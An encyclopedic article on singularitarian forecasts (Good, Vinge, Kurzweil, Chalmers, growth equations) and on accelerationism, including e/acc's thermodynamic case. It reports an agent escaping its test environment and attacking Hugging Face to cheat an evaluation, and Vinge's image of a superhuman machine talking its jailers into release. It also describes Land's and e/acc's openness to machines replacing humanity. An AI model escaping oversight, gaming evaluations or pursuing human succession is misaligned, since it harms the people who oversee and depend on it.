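# Accelerationist and Singularitarian Visions of the Future and the Public Dispute over Them

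## What the singularity and accelerationism are

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Singularitarians expect the singularity and think people should act to bring it about or to make it go well. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or capitalist change. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea of the singularity, while accelerationism came from philosophers versed in French theory. Since 2022, an online movement that borrows from both ideas has brought them into public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

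### The singularity

The reasoning behind the forecast is older than its name. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and people still use the phrase in much the same sense, for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster or larger. Good's machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Good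 thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's argument that a machine can design a better machine leaves open how much better the new one would be and how long the work would take. His premises are consistent with very different rates of progress. If the first machine needs two years to produce its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before, the times add up as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and the total never passes four years, however many generations there are. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the designer's extra ability, every generation takes two years, and a hundred generations take two centuries.

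In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is no longer well defined, as with 1/x when x reaches zero. The shrinking series has one at the four-year mark. Physical limits would stop such a series long before it reached infinity, so most people who speak of a technological singularity use the word as a metaphor for the point beyond which we can't predict the future.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to establish that usage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier described progress as approaching "some essential singularity", but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of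 the singularity. He saw four ways to get it: computers that surpass people, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between person and machine so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had improved steadily for several decades.

Vinge used an analogy to explain why foresight should fail. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as remote from people as people are from animals, and they might create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. The analogy makes the idea vivid but does not show that the event will happen,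 and Vinge conceded that he had "only analogies to point to" for the months after it.

In his abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. He was more careful in the body of the paper, because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for the previous thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving into the future, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain.

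### Three meanings of accelerationism

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticise a line of French-influenced thought that sought "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better", as the philosopher Vincent Lê quotes him in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026). Some of those he criticised adopted the label. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an accelerationist anthology, Mackay and Avanessian call accelerationism a "political heresy" which holds that radicals should respond to capitalism by speeding up its uprooting and alienating tendencies, rather than by protesting or waiting for it to collapse. The British philosopher Nick Land, whose 1990s writings inspired much of this thought, has admirers and opponents in nearly every later branch.

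Left accelerationists want to move beyond capitalism by using what it has built. In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Williams and Srnicek argue that capitalism has begun to hold technology back, producing patent wars and marginally better gadgets instead of space travel and shorter working hours. They would keep the existing infrastructure as "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism" and use economic modelling and network analysis in planning. They write that Land "confuses speed with acceleration", since capitalism moves fast only within limits that it never changes. They also disagree with techno-utopians, who expect technology to dissolve social conflict by itself. Williams and Srnicek want to use technology to win such conflicts.

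Technological accelerationism still relies on the market to drive change. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement begun in 2022 that wants to advance AI and other technology as fast as possible. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the movement's founders believe that the tech world has become captive to a single way of thinking and could lose the benefits of technology because it fears the future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who adopted the label, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that the "techno-capital machine" serves people: "All the machines work for us." Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a variant, d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies first. In arguments about AI, "accelerationism" without an adjective nearly always means the technological kind.

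Terrorism researchers and security agencies also use "accelerationism" for a militant form, which Kriner's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* defines as a set of tactics and strategies for worsening a society's latent divisions, often through violence, to hasten its collapse. Most of its adherents are neofascists or white supremacists. *Behind the Skull Mask* (Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues, 2024) includes among militant accelerationist attacks the shootings at a Pittsburgh synagogue, at a Walmart in El Paso and at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the gunman killed 51 people. When the head of Australia's security agency listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats in 2024, he meant these militants, not anyone in Silicon Valley.

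Sources disagree about how much the militants owe to the philosophers. Kriner and colleagues write that violent extremists began to merge their own views with the philosophical idea from the mid-2000s, and Kriner finds in both a similar critique of the contradictions between capitalism and liberalism. *White Supremacists Embrace Accelerationism* (2019), a page by the American anti-extremism organisation ADL, suggests a weaker link, in which white supremacists adopted the terminology for their own desire to hasten collapse. Either way, violent accelerationism overlaps with the political theory and shares little except the name with the technological kind. E/acc's supporters want to build on the present order and make it richer, and a race war or a ruined power grid would defeat their purpose.

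### Two separate questions

Predicting whether a singularity will happen does not settle whether people ought to hurry it.

Good and Vinge both expected machines to surpass people, but drew different lessons. Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already written that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

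Vinge was gloomier, listing physical extinction among the possible outcomes and doubting that anyone could keep a superhuman machine under control. He compared such a machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and eventually talks them into opening the door. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, and that competition would favour the dangerous versions. He did not call for a ban, because he thought each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbade it would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he believed people could still influence the conditions under which the change began.

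Someone may also regard AI as a technology like electricity, expect no intelligence explosion, and still want it quickly for medicines and cheaper goods. The main parties to the dispute divide roughly as follows.

| Party | Is a singularity coming? | Should people hurry? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful singularitarians | Yes, and it can go very well | Usually yes, though many want safeguards |
| Safety advocates | Many think so, perhaps soon | No: precautions first, or a slower pace |
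| Accelerationists who expect only ordinary technology | No, or it hardly matters | Yes |
| Sceptics | No, or much later than singularitarians say | No common answer |
| Ideology critics | Most doubt it; some call the question a distraction | No: they object to the goal itself |

Outsiders usually associate the word "singularitarian" with the hopeful view, whose most famous holder is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want precautions or a slower pace. Their opponents call them "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Many safety advocates are also singularitarians by the definition above, since they expect superintelligence and are working to make its arrival go well. They differ from the hopeful singularitarians mainly over how likely disaster is and what to do about it. E/acc supporters appear in two rows of the table because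 some look forward to a singularity and others simply want more energy, more companies and less regulation.

Sceptics expect AI to advance, or to change society, more slowly than singularitarians do. They dispute the evidence and the dates, and some may favour rapid development because the technology looks manageable to them. Ideology critics object mainly that these visions form a belief system that serves the powerful or devalues humans. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, argues that the movement turns technology "from a social reality into a mythic force" and so hides who controls it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they regard as linked: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Such critics are alarmed partly by succession, the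 idea that machine minds should, or may rightly, replace humanity. Some accelerationists accept that idea, but Andreessen's talk of machines that work for us suggests that he does not.

### Falsifiability, straw men and steelmen

People on all sides of the dispute repeatedly accuse their opponents of making claims that could never be proved wrong and of attacking views nobody holds.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "The bus comes at eight every weekday" is falsifiable, since a single weekday without an eight o'clock bus would contradict it. "The bus will come eventually" is not, because however long someone waits, the bus may still be on its way. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but nobody could find out if it were false.

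Vinge's essay contains claims of both sorts. His dates can turn out to be wrong, although he hedged them slightly with "I'll be surprised". He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, people would see hardware improvements begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". But he also claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will. If it never arrived, a defender could always reply that it must have been impossible. Popper's test also applies less well to the question of whether to hurry, because observation can refute a forecast of cures or disasters but cannot by itself refute a judgement about how much risk the cures are worth.

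A straw man is a weaker or more extreme version of an opponent's view, attacked in place of the real one. For example, one flatmate suggests ordering fewer takeaways, and the other answers, "So you want us to live on bread and water." To steelman a view is to state its strongest version before answering it. The second flatmate could reply instead, "You're saying we'd save enough by summer to pay for a holiday, and we'd eat better too. I still think the time we'd lose cooking matters more." A steelman may improve on what the opponent actually said, so it tests the idea but is an unreliable guide to what the person believes. When the opponent is a group, even an accurate quotation from an extreme member can misrepresent everyone else.

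The violent meaning of accelerationism caused an early dispute of this kind. In November 2019 the news site Vox published an article by Zack Beauchamp that linked accelerationism to white-nationalist killings. *I'm not even trying to be controversial here but accelerationism* (Xenogothic, 2019), a post on a blog sympathetic to the philosophy, called the article the same journalistic misreading that people had been trying to correct for six years. Whitaker, in *Acceleration How?*, asked how an obscure theory had become a global ideology of terror and replied, "It didn't." The complaint is fair against anyone who says the philosophers recommended murder, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that murderers took up the word, since the Christchurch gunman put "accelerationism" in a section heading of his manifesto.

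## The case that a technological singularity is coming

People who expect a singularity give different reasons for it, and a critic can refute one without refuting the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who later became a prominent safety advocate, complained that people were mashing these reasons together into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

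### Yudkowsky's three schools

Ray Kurzweil is the chief advocate of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives, when in fact technology helps produce more technology and the pace of change rises. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when AI will arrive.

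The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is named after the boundary around a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. It mainly claims that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on the brain will make the future different in kind. Its stronger claim is that nobody can predict anything after that point. For example, a spectator would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move next. But any spectator could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur, which is a weakness in the stronger claim.

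Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and machine minds would far surpass human ones before reaching any physical limit.

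The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone might, for example, extend that trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The event horizon school would object that nobody can predict what such an AI would do. The intelligence explosion school would say that progress will outpace the trend once machines do the research.

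The schools therefore need different evidence. A century of steady gains in computing supports accelerating change, but it is weak evidence that a machine could redesign itself. If AI went on improving smoothly under human direction for another fifty years, that would be consistent with accelerating change, but the prediction of an intelligence explosion would look mistaken.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

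Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the present rate of progress will continue. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tells of a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work might take a century at the current rate. But he believed that the rate doubled every decade, and so expected a century's worth of progress in 25 years. (Plain doubling every ten years would take about thirty, which hardly changes the point.)

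Ray Kurzweil's explanation for accelerating technological progress starts with feedback. He argues that evolution, including the development of technology, uses the products of one stage to make the next. The first computer engineers drew their designs on paper, while later ones designed with the help of computers. Success also attracts more money, which increases the growth rate itself.

No single method can sustain this growth. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In *Celebrating*, a set of reissued essays, Kurzweil (2020) gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers kept shrinking them in the 1950s until smaller tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already selling in portable radios, and they began their own S-curve. When one method slows, investors have more reason to fund its replacement.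 Kurzweil argues that the successive S-curves join into one long exponential curve.

To test this on computing, he took 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the speed that $1,000 bought, after inflation. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line on his logarithmic scale, but the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The formula he fitted to the data rises from one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

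To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil chose the computing power of the human brain as the level to reach. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, which gives a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. The curve is so steep that if the brain estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the first date would move by only about six years.

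The two main predictions of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, are human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that the merger will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

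The growth in computing per dollar cannot support those dates alone. Kurzweil acknowledges that brain-level hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods. The date for human-level AI therefore also depends on a forecast about neuroscience, or on someone finding another route to the software.

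The succession of S-curves is also less certain than the word "law" suggests. Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over when an old one fails, and his evidence is that this had happened at least four times in computing. Four successes make a fifth more likely, but they do not guarantee that a good replacement exists or will be ready in time. Exponential growth can also end when resources run out, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until they exhaust the food. Kurzweil replies that technology's main resources are human ingenuity and the tools already made. He grants that matter and energy will eventually limit growth, but he does not expect them to do so this century.

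### Chosen milestones and the missing "knee"

Kurzweil also argues that major evolutionary and technological changes have taken less and less time. The first steps of life took billions of years, the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major technological shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

Critics object that Kurzweil picks the milestones himself. In the 2005 book he answered by plotting fifteen lists compiled by others, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This means he did not choose the events to suit his theory, but everyone who made those lists lives near the present, and people know and care more about recent events. If a historian names great events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, so history appears to speed up towards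 the historian's own lifetime. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the computing plot, because the plot measures a quantity. Kurzweil still had to decide which machines to include, but no selection could have produced a 250-trillion-fold rise by itself. The objection applies much more strongly to his claim that the law covers all technology. Most of his other examples come from fields that also improved quickly, such as computer memory, DNA sequencing and communications, and they leave out counterexamples such as passenger jets, which fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s.

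Another objection is that an exponential curve has no "knee", the point where people often say it turns upwards, and so no distinct "nearly vertical phase", which is how Kurzweil describes the singularity. Something that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in every ten years, early or late, and the apparent bend moves when someone redraws the graph on another scale. The doubling time in Kurzweil's computing curve shrinks, but that curve also rises smoothly. He concedes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity", and says the break exists only from the viewpoint of people with today's brains.

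A smooth curve can still cross a level that matters, so the objection doesn't refute the forecast, even though it is correct about the curve. Kurzweil often tells the story of an emperor who owes an inventor one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. The emperor goes bankrupt when the debt exceeds the rice in his stores, although the doubling on that square is the same as on any other. A singularitarian therefore needs a separate reason to think that human-level intelligence is such a level, which the feedback argument is meant to supply.

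### The feedback argument in one equation

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil assumed that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available. These assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth. Real feedback might be weaker or stronger than that, and a simple equation covers all the cases:

dI/dt = c · I^k

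Here I is the ability of AI systems, including their ability to do AI research, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and k describes how strongly the speed responds as ability rises. Let I start at 1 and c be 0.1, so ability initially grows at 10% a year whatever the value of k.

| k | I after 1 year | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years | Time until I = 100 |
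|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 180 years |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 1.11 | 4 | 400 | infinite | 18 years |

The value of k determines how much faster AI improves when AI researchers become more able. Doubling their ability makes AI improve about 1.4 times as fast if k is 0.5, twice as fast if k is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if k is 1.5. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and treats it as the key issue.

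Two effects reduce those returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find once someone has found the easy ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows how economists' models combine the two. In his version, I is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and k equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ is 1 if extra researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do, while β is larger the faster good ideas run out. Feedback is explosive when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, for instance, k is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.7 when β is 1.

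Much of the dispute depends on k because modest differences in its value lead to completely different futures, and early measurements hardly help to determine it. After one year the three cases in the table differ by about half a per cent, far less than the error in any measure of AI ability, so a singularitarian and a sceptic could accept the same data and still disagree. Ord goes further and argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion.

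A value above 1 does not by itself mean that a singularity is near. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date for any exponent k above 1, but that the date recedes as k approaches 1. With the numbers used here, the date is 100 years away if k is 1.1 and 1,000 years away if k is 1.01.

Ord traces the infinity to the equation's unrealistic assumption that every gain feeds back instantly. In practice, training a new model takes months, and developing new chip-making machinery can take decades. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however short, only a limited number of rounds fit into twenty years, so ability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

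Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over research from people, settle into a steady but much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. This would be less dramatic than the last row of the table, but it could still be dangerous. Even without an explosion, if AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

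The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. The same progress therefore has a k of 0 in Elo and 1 in odds. Ord notes that switching to a logarithm cannot create or remove an infinity, so the idea of a runaway process has some meaning even without an agreed unit of intelligence.

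AI can also speed up its own development by more than one route. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. They expect AI to automate the software work first and chip production last. Software also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Even if better software alone proved too weak to sustain an explosion, for example because software ideas were running out, better chips, or better chips and more factories to make them, might still add enough feedback.

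### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for work on consciousness, restated Good's reasoning so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

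1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument almost trivially true.

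Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulation of a mind would not really think or understand. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that merely appears superintelligent would change the world just as much. An opponent can still hold that something non-physical drives the brain, or that evolution needed enormous luck, and Chalmers admits that neither possibility is fully ruled out.

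The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve a working system's learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thinks people will either build AI by an extendible method or build it another way and then use that AI to find an extendible method.

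The third premise relies on Good's explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation takes the same time, this means a k of at least 1. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

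Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing designed a computer without being very much more intelligent than the average person. The example is suggestive but weak, because Turing built on the work of many other people, and one great success does not show that the next equally large gain in ability would have as great an effect. Chalmers has a better fallback argument, which is that machines that stopped getting much cleverer but became far faster would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

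Chalmers treats the word "intelligence" more carefully than critics have sometimes allowed. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a comment on the website of the IEET, a futurist institute, objected that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers defines all three in his 2010 paper. He also restates the argument there for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. They need only accept that some ability, such as programming, improves the capacity to build systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. Chalmers leaves open whether programming ability would bring, for example, scientific judgement or political skill with it.

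He thought that if a singularity did not happen, the most likely reason would be a conscious decision to stop. He considered software the main bottleneck and distrusted forecasts based on hardware. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but he put the chance of its arriving by 2100 at somewhat over one-half. None of the argument's premises depends on the dates Kurzweil predicted.

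The paper drew 26 published commentaries. In his response, Chalmers said it aimed to show that people should take the possibility seriously. The argument does show this, because to dismiss the possibility, anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system needs some reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit or that improvement fades quickly above it. But the argument does not show that the change will be fast, because "within decades" at each step allows for a transition lasting most of a lifetime.

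### What recent singularitarians promise

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, repeats his dates of 2029 and 2045 and predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to remote computers. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia*, that he now expected human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045, down from the earlier figure of a billionfold. He has kept the date but cut the predicted growth by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten years of progress at one doubling a year.

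Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a milder change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. People would still love their families and swim in lakes, and they would soon get used to each advance, as they already had with ChatGPT.

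Altman's essay draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. It takes the event horizon from Vinge's, although Altman goes on to describe life on the far side of it. He follows the accelerating change school in describing progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and so accepts that the curve has no knee. He calls scientists' use of AI to improve AI a "larval version" of the self-improvement in Good's argument, and writes that if people could do ten years of research in one year or one month, the rate of progress would obviously be different. But his confidence that living through the singularity will feel manageable depends on the curve staying smooth, and under the strong form of the intelligence explosion it would not.

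Altman attaches conditions to his promises. He wants researchers first to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants superintelligence to become cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country having too much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, welcomed the essay's openness but criticized it for reassuring readers when, he thought, things would turn out badly by default.

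In July 2026 Altman said in an interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk said much the same on X that month, in reply to a post about recent AI advances. In one of these, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this fell short of a singularity, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Altman describes the singularity as gradual, which makes such disagreements hard to settle. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people can then treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived.

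By December, Altman was again describing the singularity as a future event. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He was less sure of the timing, because he found it hard to judge what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He also called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reluctantly concluded that governments must limit how fast and how far AI may improve itself. He said his confidence that full self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

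## Effective accelerationism and its arguments from physics and markets

Altman reluctantly supports limits on AI, which puts him at odds with the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). They argued in 2022 that the laws of thermodynamics favour a universe full of intelligence, that free markets are part of the same process, and that people should help that process along.

### From Nick Land to e/acc

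In the 1990s Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant formed the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a loose group of students, writers and artists. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had described capitalism as a force that dissolves every settled order, and the CCRU combined that idea with cybernetics, science fiction and dance music. Land came to treat capitalism and AI as a single process that uses people to build itself and will one day no longer need them. He called whatever holds this process back the "human security system". In Blaze Media's summary, acceleration would destroy that system's controls and let a superior AI take its place in evolution.

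Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) argues that by the time Noys named accelerationism in 2010, it was mainly a response to the financial crash of 2008 and only partly a continuation of 1990s theory. Governments and citizens had denounced capitalism's recurring crises, yet no new system had emerged, and writers on the left wanted to know why. Williams and Srnicek's 2013 manifesto was one response.

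Effective accelerationism (e/acc) kept the manifesto's enthusiasm for technology but rejected its support for planning. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis, several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja said that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword". The name is a retort to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and include many safety advocates.

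Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the chip company Extropic. In July 2026 he restated his philosophy in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He called himself "Landian" because he believes capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He also used the CCRU's word "hyperstition", a fiction that comes true because people act on it. He said that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely.

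### The argument in six steps

Verdon wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022 with another pseudonymous poster, Bayeslord. It is a long list of short points, but they add up to an argument:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Physics makes futures in which this happens exponentially more likely.
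2. Evolution is a special case, because things that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence is another, working on shorter timescales, because it helps living things find resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to the ones that make good use of them.
4. Variety and competition discover useful things better than central control does.
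5. Intelligence does not need biology, so e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".
6. People should therefore speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

Someone can reject the physics and still accept the argument for markets, which economists made long before e/acc and without using thermodynamics. But e/acc relies on the physics to argue that growth is a law of nature rather than just a preference.

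### What the fluctuation theorem compares

The physicist Jeremy England, then at MIT, proposed the process in the first step and named it dissipative adaptation. To dissipate energy is to release it as heat. England built on a result that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Imagine filming a group of molecules while an outside force, such as light or shaking, pushes them around. The film records one path through their possible arrangements. If the molecules release heat Q into surroundings at temperature T along the way, then

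P(path) / P(reverse path) = exp(Q / kT)

The reverse path is the same motion run backwards, with the changes in the outside force also in reverse order. k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. If Q is 10 kT, the path is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse.

The LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates this with billiards. Friction turns the balls' motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat as pushes in the right directions. An ordinary shot releases vastly more than 10 kT of heat, so nobody ever sees one run backwards.

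Crooks's formula therefore explains why processes that release a lot of heat rarely undo themselves. It does not rank different futures, because the probability of a path equals exp(Q/kT) multiplied by the probability of its own reverse, and different paths can have very different reverses. Here are two possible futures for the same system, with made-up numbers:

| | Heat released | Chance of the reverse | Chance of happening |
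|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 10 kT | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 45,000 |
| Future B | 2 kT | 1 in 100 | about 7 in 100 |

Both futures satisfy the formula exactly. Future B is over 3,000 times more likely, although it releases only a fifth as much heat as the other. Similarly, a boulder on a ledge might have a high wall and then a deep ravine on one side, and an open, shallow ditch on the other. A fall into the ravine would release more heat and be harder to undo, but the boulder will almost certainly end up in the ditch.

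*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), the paper that inspired the e/acc argument, does compare different futures. It derives a formula in which the likelihood of an outcome depends on four things: how many microscopic arrangements produce it, how easily the system can reach it, how much heat the system releases on average on the way there, and how much that heat varies. If two outcomes are equal in the first two respects, the one with reliably high heat release is more likely.

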